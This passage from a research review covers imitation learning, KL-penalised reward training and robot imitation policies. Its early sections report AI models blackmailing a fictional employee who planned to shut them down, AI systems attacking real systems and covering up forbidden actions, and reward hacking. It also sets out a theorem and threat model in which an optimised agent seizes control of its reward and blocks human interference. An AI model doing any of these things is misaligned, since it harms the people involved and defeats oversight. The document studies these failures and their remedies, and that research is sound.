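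An imitator that follows a fixed rule for when to ask for help, such as Cohen and colleagues' design, stops acting as soon as the rule applies. A language model without such a rule can write "I should ask" and keep going, because it stops only when it produces the token that ends its response. Much of its training text consists of people considering one interpretation after another, so another interpretation can be a likely continuation. Software outside the model can limit the length of its output, but it can't make the model send the question it has already written.

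### From unfamiliar facts to unfamiliar choices

A language model that can send emails or run programs can cause more harm than a wrong answer about someone's birthplace would. In one well-known set of tests, the model plays an assistant at a fictional company, learns from emails that someone plans to shut it down, and finds compromising information about that person. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the person.

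Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that the safety training hadn't established how Claude should behave when acting alone with an email account, because nearly all of it consisted of conversations without tools. They hypothesized that the model instead relied on its pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

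This fallback differs from the one in the trivia experiments, where the questions had a familiar form but asked about unknown facts, and the model gave the kind of answer that fine-tuning had associated with unknown facts. Here the model had the facts, but the situation had a new form, and the model seems to have imitated its older demonstrators, the writers of web text and science fiction, rather than the newer ones.

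The obvious remedy was to demonstrate good behaviour in similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept only the responses in which the AI didn't do so. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
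|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand demonstrations of the right action in situations close to the target one barely helped. Demonstrations that also gave good reasons for the action worked far better. To produce them, the researchers gave Claude instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning while it wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The demonstrator was therefore the same kind of model as the imitator but with better instructions, and the imitator learned to respond similarly without those instructions.

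Surprisingly, the small advice dataset in the last row of the table did as well on the tests as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests, and it did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. In the advice data, a person describes a hard problem and Claude helps them think it through. The AI faces no temptation of its own and uses no tools. The dataset's effect depended on the quality of the answers. Claude revised each answer against the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

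Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the fallback. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, written to look like ordinary pretraining text. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

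### Why alignment training sometimes fails to carry over

Other results are less encouraging. In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

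In a test at another company, training documents had less effect on a model the further a situation was from those in the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the good action in a dilemma, another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the bad action, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

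On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on good-action documents did best and the one trained on bad-action documents did worst, as expected. In realistic conversations, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted on its own, the three averages were not significantly different. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the bad-action version did better than the good-action version. OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation, though they suggest that training on any documents about the subject may make later training more effective.

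The conflict with Kutasov and colleagues is only partial, because their own failed attempt at alignment training also generalised poorly. Training Claude on scenarios like the tests lowered the measured rate but did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public model whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without them.

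The document experiments also differed in ways that could have affected their results. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between two actions in particular scenarios, whereas Anthropic's described a whole character and the reasons behind it. OpenAI deliberately left out all safety training, so its later training did not build on what the documents taught. In Anthropic's experiments, the documents and the later training against harm reinforced each other. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them explains the difference in results.

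How far training carries over may also depend on which features the new situation shares with the old one. The advice data look nothing like the blackmail test, but both involve deciding whether a good goal justifies breaking a rule. The similar scenarios share the test's emails, threats and tempting opportunity, and a model can learn to avoid that particular temptation without learning anything about rules. On this reading, the advice data are closer to the test in the respect that matters. This is only an interpretation, and it would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which datasets would work.

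Some of the disagreement remains, because Lindsey's remark covers efforts to shape Claude's character, which was the purpose of the constitution documents. Kutasov and colleagues found a sign of the same weakness. After the training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, having learned what Claude is like without fully applying it to itself.

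Narrower aims seem easier to meet. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But reducing deception on a second deception test is a smaller generalization than preventing blackmail by training on advice about a copyright dispute.

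The successes may also be slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and describe this trial and error as one of the most important parts of the work. Each time a developer keeps the dataset that does best on a distant test, that test becomes a slightly worse guide to situations nobody has tested. The advice data also did well on the separate audit, which gives some reassurance, but the audit too covers only failures that someone had already thought of.

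## An optimiser can exploit what an imitator does not rule out (late 2024 onward)

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited how far the model could depart from an imitator of human text. The model still learned to say nothing to the student, although human teachers rarely respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence. The limit did little to prevent this because the imitator gave silence a small probability, and reward training raised it.

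They also proved that an idealised imitator has the same weakness, and that more data barely reduces it.

### Reward training with a penalty

Reward training of a language model usually starts from an imitator, the base policy. The reward is never quite what the developers want, so they often add a penalty for departing from the base policy. Training then looks for the agent with the highest value of

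average reward − β × KL(agent, base policy)

where KL(agent, base policy) is the KL divergence from the agent to the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best policy for this objective:

agent(a) = base(a) × exp(reward(a)/β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the base policy is the demonstrator, and at a dead traffic light she stops with probability 0.9, creeps forward with probability 0.1 and never drives through at full speed. Multiplying a probability of zero by any number still gives zero, so no reward can make the agent drive through at full speed. Acts that she commits very rarely also carry a large penalty. If the agent always takes an action that has probability q under the base policy, its divergence from that policy is log(1/q), which is 20.7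 nats for a one-in-a-billion act.

An imitator of this driver might give stopping, creeping and full speed probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose the reward is 0 for stopping, 0.5 for creeping and 1 for full speed, because the designers wanted a car that doesn't dawdle. With β = 1, the agent drives through at full speed 2.5% of the time. This rises to 43% with β = 0.2 and 94% with β = 0.1.

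*GARDO* is a method for training image generators, and *GARDO* (2025) puts the same formula in terms of two outputs, x and y:

agent(x)/agent(y) = base(x)/base(y) × exp((reward(x) − reward(y))/β)

If x and y are equally likely under the base policy, the agent's preference between them depends only on the reward, even if the worse one is wrongly given the higher reward. If their rewards are equal, the agent keeps the base policy's ratio. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies the equal-reward case to answers that earn full reward by cheating. If 5% of the base policy's full-reward answers to some prompt are cheats, then 5% of the optimal agent's full-reward answers will be too, whatever the value of β.

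### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that means two towns close to a third are also close to each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent and a demonstrator can both be within an arbitrarily small divergence of the same imitator while the divergence from agent to demonstrator is infinite.

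The proof needs only two actions. Suppose the demonstrator always stops, and the imitator drives through with probability 0.01. The divergence from demonstrator to imitator is 0.01 nats, so behaviour cloning has almost minimised its objective. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from agent to imitator. But the agent sometimes drives through, which the demonstrator never does, so the divergence from agent to demonstrator is infinite. Behaviour cloning makes the first divergence small and the penalty keeps the second small, but neither controls the divergence from agent to demonstrator, which is the one that matters for safety.

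Limiting total variation distance instead can make things worse. This distance measures how much probability has moved between actions, regardless of which actions gain it. An agent allowed to shift 5% of its probability could put that 5% on driving through at full speed, even if the base policy matched the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, only the actions that maximise the reward gain probability, which is close to the worst possible result when maximising the reward is the outcome to avoid.

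### A reward-seeking twin for every model

The main theorem concerns an imitator that averages over every possible program for predicting the demonstrator, with a prior weight of 2^(−n) for a program n bits long. This method, called Solomonoff induction, gives simpler explanations more weight but rules out nothing a computer could calculate. No real computer can carry it out exactly.

The theorem also needs an event that a short program can recognise and that has never happened before. For the car, it could be the first time that every traffic light in view is dead. The proof then goes like this:

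1. Take any program that models the demonstrator.
2. Write a twin that runs this program until the event happens. From then on, the twin searches for a policy with an expected reward above some target and follows that policy.
3. The twin is at most D bits longer than the original. These bits describe the event, the reward, the target, and the code for searching and switching.
4. The twin's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−D) times the original's.
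5. Until the event, the twin and the original make identical predictions. Every recording changes both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.
6. This holds for every model, and all the weights add up to one. When the event happens, the twins together have at least 2^(−D) of the total.

All the twins now predict the same reward-seeking policy. For any course of action, therefore,

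imitator's probability ≥ 2^(−D) × reward-seeking policy's probability

The KL divergence from the reward-seeking policy to the imitator is the average logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities. The ratio is never more than 2^D, so

KL(reward-seeking policy, imitator) ≤ log(2^D) = D × ln 2 nats

If D is 20, the twins have at least one part in 1,048,576 of the weight, and the agent can switch to seeking reward for at most 13.9 nats. (The 2024 paper prints the limit as D divided by log 2, which gives 28.9 nats. That is still true, but about twice as large as the proof requires.)

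This calculation does not include the demonstrator's character. However careful a driver she is, the imitator does not rule out that she drives completely differently when the lights go out, because no recording shows what she does then.

The 13.9 nats also cover the rest of the agent's life. This kind of imitator treats each new action, including the agent's own, as evidence about who is acting. Suppose the twins start with 1/1,048,576 of the weight and assign each reward-seeking action a probability of 1, while all the other models assign it 0.1.

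| Reward-seeking actions taken | Twins' share of the weight | Total divergence so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 9.2 |
| 6 | 49% | 13.1 |
| 8 | 99% | 13.85 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 13.86 |

After eight such actions, the imitator assigns a high probability to further reward-seeking, so continuing uses almost none of the agent's allowance. The agent can also keep its whole allowance until something simple and new happens, because copying the imitator exactly uses none of it.

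### Why more recordings barely help

A longer record weakens the argument mainly by using up simple events, so that the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that first happened to you in your second month of life. A longer record also makes the imitator a better copy, which one would expect to justify a looser limit, but this effect is less important.

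The number of bits rises extremely slowly. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The proof uses step numbers. "This is step T" happens only once, so it is a new event when it happens, and some large values of T have very short descriptions.

The event used to prove the theorem might lie very far in the future, but other simple events come soon. The agent will reach a power of two before the number of steps doubles, and a program can identify that step by its exponent. Step 2^30 is about a billion and step 2^60 is about a billion billion, but naming 60 instead of 30 takes only roughly one more bit, or 0.7 nats. A billion times more data would therefore justify raising the limit only slightly.

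The number of bits needed to describe the target can also grow. The twin's program has to contain the target multiplied by the probability of the whole history so far, which is a tiny number with endless digits. But the proof doesn't require a particular target, so one can choose a target that makes the product short to write down. If the history has a probability of about one in 2^1,000,000, the product can be a power of two with the target still within a factor of two of the best possible reward. Writing down the exponent takes about 20 bits plus some overhead. Each further halving of the gap between the target and the best possible reward takes about one more bit.

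The theorem is about reward, and it implies disaster only under further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent could secure it permanently only by taking control of its own reward and preventing people from interfering. They also assume that the agent is clever enough to find such a plan. The twin's program can be short even if the plan is complicated, because the program only has to contain a procedure for finding the plan.

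### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. One copy wrote the student's lines, and another served as the base policy for the agent, which wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small sentiment-rating program gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

Companies often add a fixed penalty per token, but Cohen and colleagues couldn't get this to work. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They instead capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a cap of 20 nats and four with a cap of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

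An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a conversation, and their total reward can be higher than that of ordinary turns. With invented numbers, eight ordinary exchanges of 32 tokens with a reward of 0.9 each would earn 7.2, while 32 silent exchanges of eight tokens would earn 16.

With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget in the first few turns establishing a pattern in which neither side spoke. Silence was then the natural continuation, and the agent could keep it up with very little further divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't force the student's replies to be empty, and it switched to single spacing only some of the time.

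A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy would do about once in 22,000 conversations. A budget of 20 nats lets it always do something the base policy would do about once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. This is a guess about the training text, but if it is right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator and more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copies.

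They then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the allowed divergence per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Developers tracking the average divergence per token would have seen it improve even though the agent behaved no more normally.

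GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the one from the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher was better | Less optimised teacher was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

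The experiment supports several parts of the theory. The imitator did not rule out simple behaviour that its demonstrators would hardly ever show, the optimiser found that behaviour, and most of the divergence from the imitator came at the start. But the theorem also depends on reward-seeking being simple, and the experiment offers no evidence for that, because silence would be just as simple if it earned nothing. The experiment also didn't include an unprecedented event, since a chat between a teacher and a student is ordinary material for Mixtral. It used only one reward function, one base model and six agents.

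### How many bits does a real twin need?

A budget of 20 nats is 28.9 bits, or less than four bytes. It is hard to believe that code for recognising an event, planning ahead and maximising a reward would fit into that. Even a remarkably short program of 200 bytes is 1,600 bits long, and its twin argument gives a limit of about 1,100 nats. So the theorem may well not guarantee any alarming behaviour for budgets as tight as those in the experiment.

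But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for planning would make the twins much shorter. For a neural network, the relevant quantity is the probability it gives to a sudden change towards seeking reward, which nobody has measured. A network trained on thousands of stories about people who change when they get the chance might give such a change a fairly high probability.

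Real networks also generalise differently from Solomonoff induction. The image classifiers that Kang and colleagues studied drifted towards an average answer on unfamiliar inputs. An imitator that does this spreads its probability over actions that were common in its recordings, which wouldn't include a clever plan for seizing control of the reward. An optimiser could still pick whichever common action produced the most reward, however badly it suited the situation. Cohen and colleagues accept that their imitator is unrealistic, but they describe Solomonoff induction as "unbelievably careful and open-minded probabilistic reasoning". If such reasoning goes wrong, they argue, we should worry about learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. I put less weight on this argument than on the experiment, because it isn't obvious that better networks become more open-minded in the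 relevant way.

How long the agent runs matters as much as how tight the limit is, because the theorem applies a single limit to the agent's whole life. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is 0.078 nats per token. At that rate an agent would accumulate 1,100 nats after about 14,000 tokens, and a program that works for hours can easily exceed that length. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh is in a better position, because the base policy is no longer conditioned on the earlier reward-seeking actions, so switching to reward-seeking uses up nats again in each conversation.

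### A base policy that rules more out

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it. As long as the correct model is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Smaller probabilities in the base policy mean a larger divergence, so

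KL(agent, pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent, demonstrator)

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, which ordinary imitation couldn't guarantee.

In the earlier example of two models of a driver at a dead traffic light, the correct model never drives through at full speed and the other does so 30% of the time. The table shows how far, in nats, an agent that always takes the same action diverges from each model.

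| Base policy | Always stop | Always creep | Always full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.11 | 2.3 | infinite |
| Weighted average of the models | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Lowest probability | 0.69 | 2.3 | infinite |

Driving through at full speed incurs about the same penalty as creeping if the imitator uses the weighted average of its models' probabilities, but it is impossible if the imitator uses the lowest probability. Including a reward-seeking twin can't change that, because adding a model can't raise the minimum.

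Stopping also uses more of the agent's budget, even though the demonstrator nearly always stops. When the models disagree completely, every action has a probability of zero, so no agent can stay within any budget. The agent must then be free not to act, and ideally a person takes over. The method therefore needs people on hand, perhaps indefinitely. It would also hold back an agent that could do much better than people. And it still depends on an approximation that nobody knows how to compute well.

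Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get caution out of the same open-minded prior by applying it to the world instead of the demonstrator. Their agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but considers it possible that a reward could be −L, where L is very large. Whenever something simple happens for the first time, some short programs predict that every reward from then on will be −L, and no past experience can refute them. If these programs have a share p of the weight, the agent's expected reward per step is at most

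1 − (L + 1) × p

When its estimate falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. With p at one in 1,048,576, this happens if L is at least about 2.1 million.

The same small, persistent probability that made the imitator permissive makes this agent cautious, because an optimiser can choose to act like the reward-seeking twin but can't choose which theory of the world is true. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough L, the optimising part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time.

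The agent again forgoes unusual but useful acts, since it can't tell good novelties from bad ones. It may be barred from a result simply because no mentor could achieve it. The agent also isn't computable, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. The expected number of steps on which it defers for safety is finite, but the proven limit is about 15 billion when L is 2.1 million, the discount factor is 0.99 and the true world has a prior weight of 2^(−100).

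### When the useful act is the unusual one

Penalising unusual behaviour would cause a problem even if the imitator copied the demonstrator perfectly. People can often judge results better than they can produce them, so they may rightly reward a chess program for winning with moves they would never have played. The penalty would discourage such moves along with harmful ones.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether a penalty of any strength can favour the intended policy over an exploit. In four small grid worlds, it compares a safe starting policy, an intended policy trained on the true reward, and a policy that exploits a flawed reward. The penalty depends on how far the situations an agent visits diverge from those the safe policy visits. For example, if the safe policy earns 10, the intended policy earns 12 at a divergence of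 2, and the exploit earns 20 at a divergence of 3, then no penalty makes the intended policy score highest, because it beats the safe policy only if the penalty per unit of divergence is below 1 and beats the exploit only if that penalty is above 8.

Real runs often had this problem. With KL divergence as the measure, no penalty strength worked in any of the 10 runs in two of the four worlds. In the third world, a suitable strength existed in either none or four of the 10 runs, depending on how the policies chose their actions. In the fourth, one existed in either all 10 or five. The safe policy was known exactly, so imitation errors did not contribute to these failures.

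A weak KL penalty may be there to stabilise training rather than for safety. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, and again in the 2025 conference version, that all cutting-edge language models have a KL penalty to a predictive base policy. But *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that some training methods for reasoning models leave it out to improve performance. In that work, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With β that small, an extra reward of 0.01 in the plain objective would make up for a divergence of 100 nats, so the penalty can hardly rule anything out.

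Another approach is to make the reward pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers. An agent trained on it without a KL penalty performed well even though it ended up far from the base policy, so divergence is not harmful in itself. But without the penalty, good performance depends on the reward model not overrating the answers the agent finds.

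### An imitator with no optimiser

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator on its own, without an optimiser, would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people accurately, so it should be unlikely to take control and let everyone die.

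This is compatible with the theorem about twins. If the twins have one millionth of the weight, an imitator that samples its actions will follow them about once in a million such events, while an optimiser can follow them every time. However, the theorem gives only a minimum for their weight, and the case for pure imitation depends on the weight being small.

Cohen and Hutter give a reason to expect this in their reply to David Krueger. Krueger had argued in 2019 that acting optimally can be a simpler idea than acting as a human would, so an imitator might describe some human actions as optimal and continue them in a way no human would. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model has to explain all the data, and that one in which people act like perfect optimisers in a few special contexts and like people everywhere else is needlessly complicated. They add that even the most painstaking human work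 looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result.

They also consider a program hidden inside the imitator that predicts well during training and pursues its own goals later. Until then, it only approves the output of the part that imitates people, and they note that this takes no intelligence. Further training should therefore gradually remove the hidden program or put its parts to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

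Another worry is that an imitator might continue a story about a superintelligent AI and act it out. Their answer is that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author won't either. That seems right, but many authors do know how to blackmail someone. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude models had treated a test as the start of a dramatic story when they blackmailed a fictional employee. An imitator with a real email account could do serious damage by acting out a similar story.

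The argument is also weakest for the most unfamiliar situations. Nobody has had total control over humanity, so no recording shows what a person would do with it, and history doesn't suggest that everyone would behave well. Cohen and Hutter's argument needs only the weaker claim that hardly anyone would choose human extinction. They conclude that regulators can treat imitators more leniently than agents trained to plan for long-term reward. That leniency would not extend to most leading chatbots, which are not pure imitators.

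## Robot policies repeat demonstrated motions in changed scenes (2025 onward)

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested whether a robot arm's policy works out its motions from what the camera shows. The arm had learned to pick up a cup from 30 demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the view from its main camera with a picture of a cat or a dog, the arm still followed one of the demonstrated motions almost exactly. If the policy worked out its motions from the camera view, an unrelated picture should have made the arm move erratically.

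### How images become motions

The arm used a Diffusion Policy, a common kind of robot imitator. It begins with random numbers representing a short series of arm positions. Guided by the camera images, a neural network removes a little of the randomness at each of many steps until a smooth motion remains. The arm carries out this motion, the cameras take new pictures, and the policy produces the next motion. Engineers typically train such a policy on 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the network often has more than 100 million parameters. They also keep training after the error on held-out demonstrations is high, which in most of machine learning is a sign that a network has memorised its data.

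A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes an instruction in words, such as "put the bowl on the stove". According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), engineers usually start from a network that has learned from images and text on the internet, then train it by imitation on large collections of robot demonstrations. The finished model predicts a chunk of several actions at once from the camera images, the position of the arm and the instruction.

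### Thirty grasps with a gap in the middle

He and colleagues placed the cup at 30 evenly spaced positions on a table, left a square in the middle empty, and recorded one demonstration per position. One camera watched the table and another sat on the robot's wrist. They then compared the policy's motions in new scenes with the recorded ones:

similarity = 1 − (distance from the new motion to the closest demonstration) / (distance between the two demonstrations closest to it)

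Each distance is an average over matching points along two motions. A perfect replay scores 1, and a motion halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the new motion is 0.5 cm from the closest demonstration, and that demonstration is 10 cm from the next closest, the score is 0.95.

When the cup stood between four demonstrated positions, the policy replayed one of the four motions instead of blending them. It also replayed demonstrations when He and colleagues moved the cup slowly through the empty square or out of the main camera's view. With unfamiliar objects or pictures in front of the camera, nearly all the close matches were to one or two demonstrations, which seem to serve as defaults. The networks in earlier experiments drifted towards an average answer on strange inputs, whereas this policy produced a single complete motion.

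The cat and dog test is a little weaker than it sounds, because the pictures replaced only the main camera's view and the wrist camera still showed the table. In seven altered scenes where the cup stayed at a demonstrated position, the policy replayed the right motion in five and a wrong one in two. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether a motion works, so a perfect replay that misses the cup still scores 1.

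Replaying demonstrated motions can work surprisingly well. If the demonstrated cup positions form a grid with 5 cm spacing, a cup inside the grid is never more than about 3.5 cm from one of them. The policy also chooses again after each short motion, so it can switch to a better-matching demonstration as the arm approaches the cup.

### A lookup table that does the same job

If the policy is only looking up motions, a much simpler program should do as well. He et al. built such a program, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small network turns the current images into a list of numbers, the program finds the recorded moment with the most similar list, and the arm repeats the motion that followed that moment. Both ALT and the Diffusion Policy completed the grasp at every demonstrated position. ALT needed about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 megabytes of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds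 and 5.3 gigabytes for the Diffusion Policy.

ALT can also flag a scene as unfamiliar if no recorded moment is similar enough, and the robot then switches to a safe fallback. How often this happens depends heavily on the similarity threshold, as it did for the failure detectors that compare a scene with the demonstrations. At a threshold of 0.9, one version of ALT flagged all seven altered scenes. At 0.75, it flagged two and found the right motion in the other five, so the stricter threshold would have stopped the robot unnecessarily in those five.

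He and colleagues tested only small datasets and say that ALT needed careful tuning. Their toy experiment also gives a reason to expect different behaviour with more data. They trained diffusion models to produce points along the outline of a star. A large network trained on 20 points could only reproduce those points, but a network of the same size trained on 100,000 learned the whole outline.

*DROM* (2026) reports a diffusion model whose motions still succeeded when a bottle lay outside the demonstrated area, with the range extended by up to 24% in each horizontal direction and 8% in height. Diffusion models therefore don't always replay their demonstrations. Replay seems to come from training a very large network on very few motions.

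### Grasping at a bottle that isn't there

VLAs learn from far more data, but they also often return to positions from their training. They are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by shifts almost too small to see. When they made larger changes, success fell to zero under some of them.

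In one task, the model is told to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the model picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm closed on empty air at the bottle's usual position. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still picked up the salad dressing.

They also moved the target progressively farther. The success rate fell to zero beyond about 0.2 simulator units for two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for the newer π0.5. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two models never succeeded.

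In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of seven kinds of change separately. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten models they tested.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
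| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Objects on the table | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera hurt these models' performance far more than changing the background did, even though the task stayed the same. Changing the arm's starting position was also very damaging. It puts the arm off the demonstrated path from the first step, whereas small errors would otherwise have taken it off the path later in the run.

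The last row is higher than one might expect from Zhou and colleagues' results, partly because it combines two changes. Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target moved.

The models seem to tolerate reworded instructions because they often ignore instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, it did about as well as before on object-picking tasks, and its success rate fell substantially only on long tasks with several stages. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instruction had always been to pick up the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the soup.

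### A cue in place of the demonstrator's reason

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had described this kind of mistake years before anyone built a VLA. Their example is a driving model whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the light predicts braking just as well, and the model learns to brake when the light is on.

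Suppose the camera takes 20 pictures a second and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two of the 1,200 pictures taken each minute, the ones where she starts and stops braking, so it is 99.8% accurate. But when the model drives, the light is off at the start, so the model doesn't brake and the light never comes on. Covering the dashboard would make the model drive better, even though it would have less information.

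Something similar happened in a driving simulation that de Haan and colleagues cite. An imitator given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Drivers usually keep doing what they were just doing, so the recent path predicts the recorded actions well, but an imitator that relies on it repeats its own mistakes. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports that most VLAs still use only the current moment as input. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and policies that use them can come to rely on such cues.

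As with the dead traffic light, more recordings of the same kind don't help, because both rules fit them. De Haan and colleagues instead train a policy whose input variables can each be switched on or off. They then find which combination works by asking the demonstrator about selected situations or by running the policy with different combinations.

For robots that take instructions, the misleading cue can be the whole scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain that an operator usually records one task many times in one setting, so the picture alone reveals the task. For an action a, a scene v and an instruction ℓ, Bayes' rule gives

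π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

If every scene with a cabinet came with the instruction "open the cabinet", both probabilities of the instruction are 1 and cancel. The best policy is then p(a | v), which doesn't depend on the instruction. A model that understands "open the cabinet" therefore gets the same training loss as one that opens every cabinet it sees.

To measure how well a policy can perform this way, Lian and colleagues trained models without instructions and compared them with ordinary ones. The table gives success rates in per cent on RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, and on the four parts of LIBERO.

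| Test | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

LIBERO Goal is the exception because its ten tasks share the same arrangement of objects, and 9.8% is about what a model would get by guessing the task. This is encouraging, since it shows that models do learn to use instructions when the data force them to. Lian and colleagues' own method rewards a model for choosing actions that are more likely with the instruction than without it:

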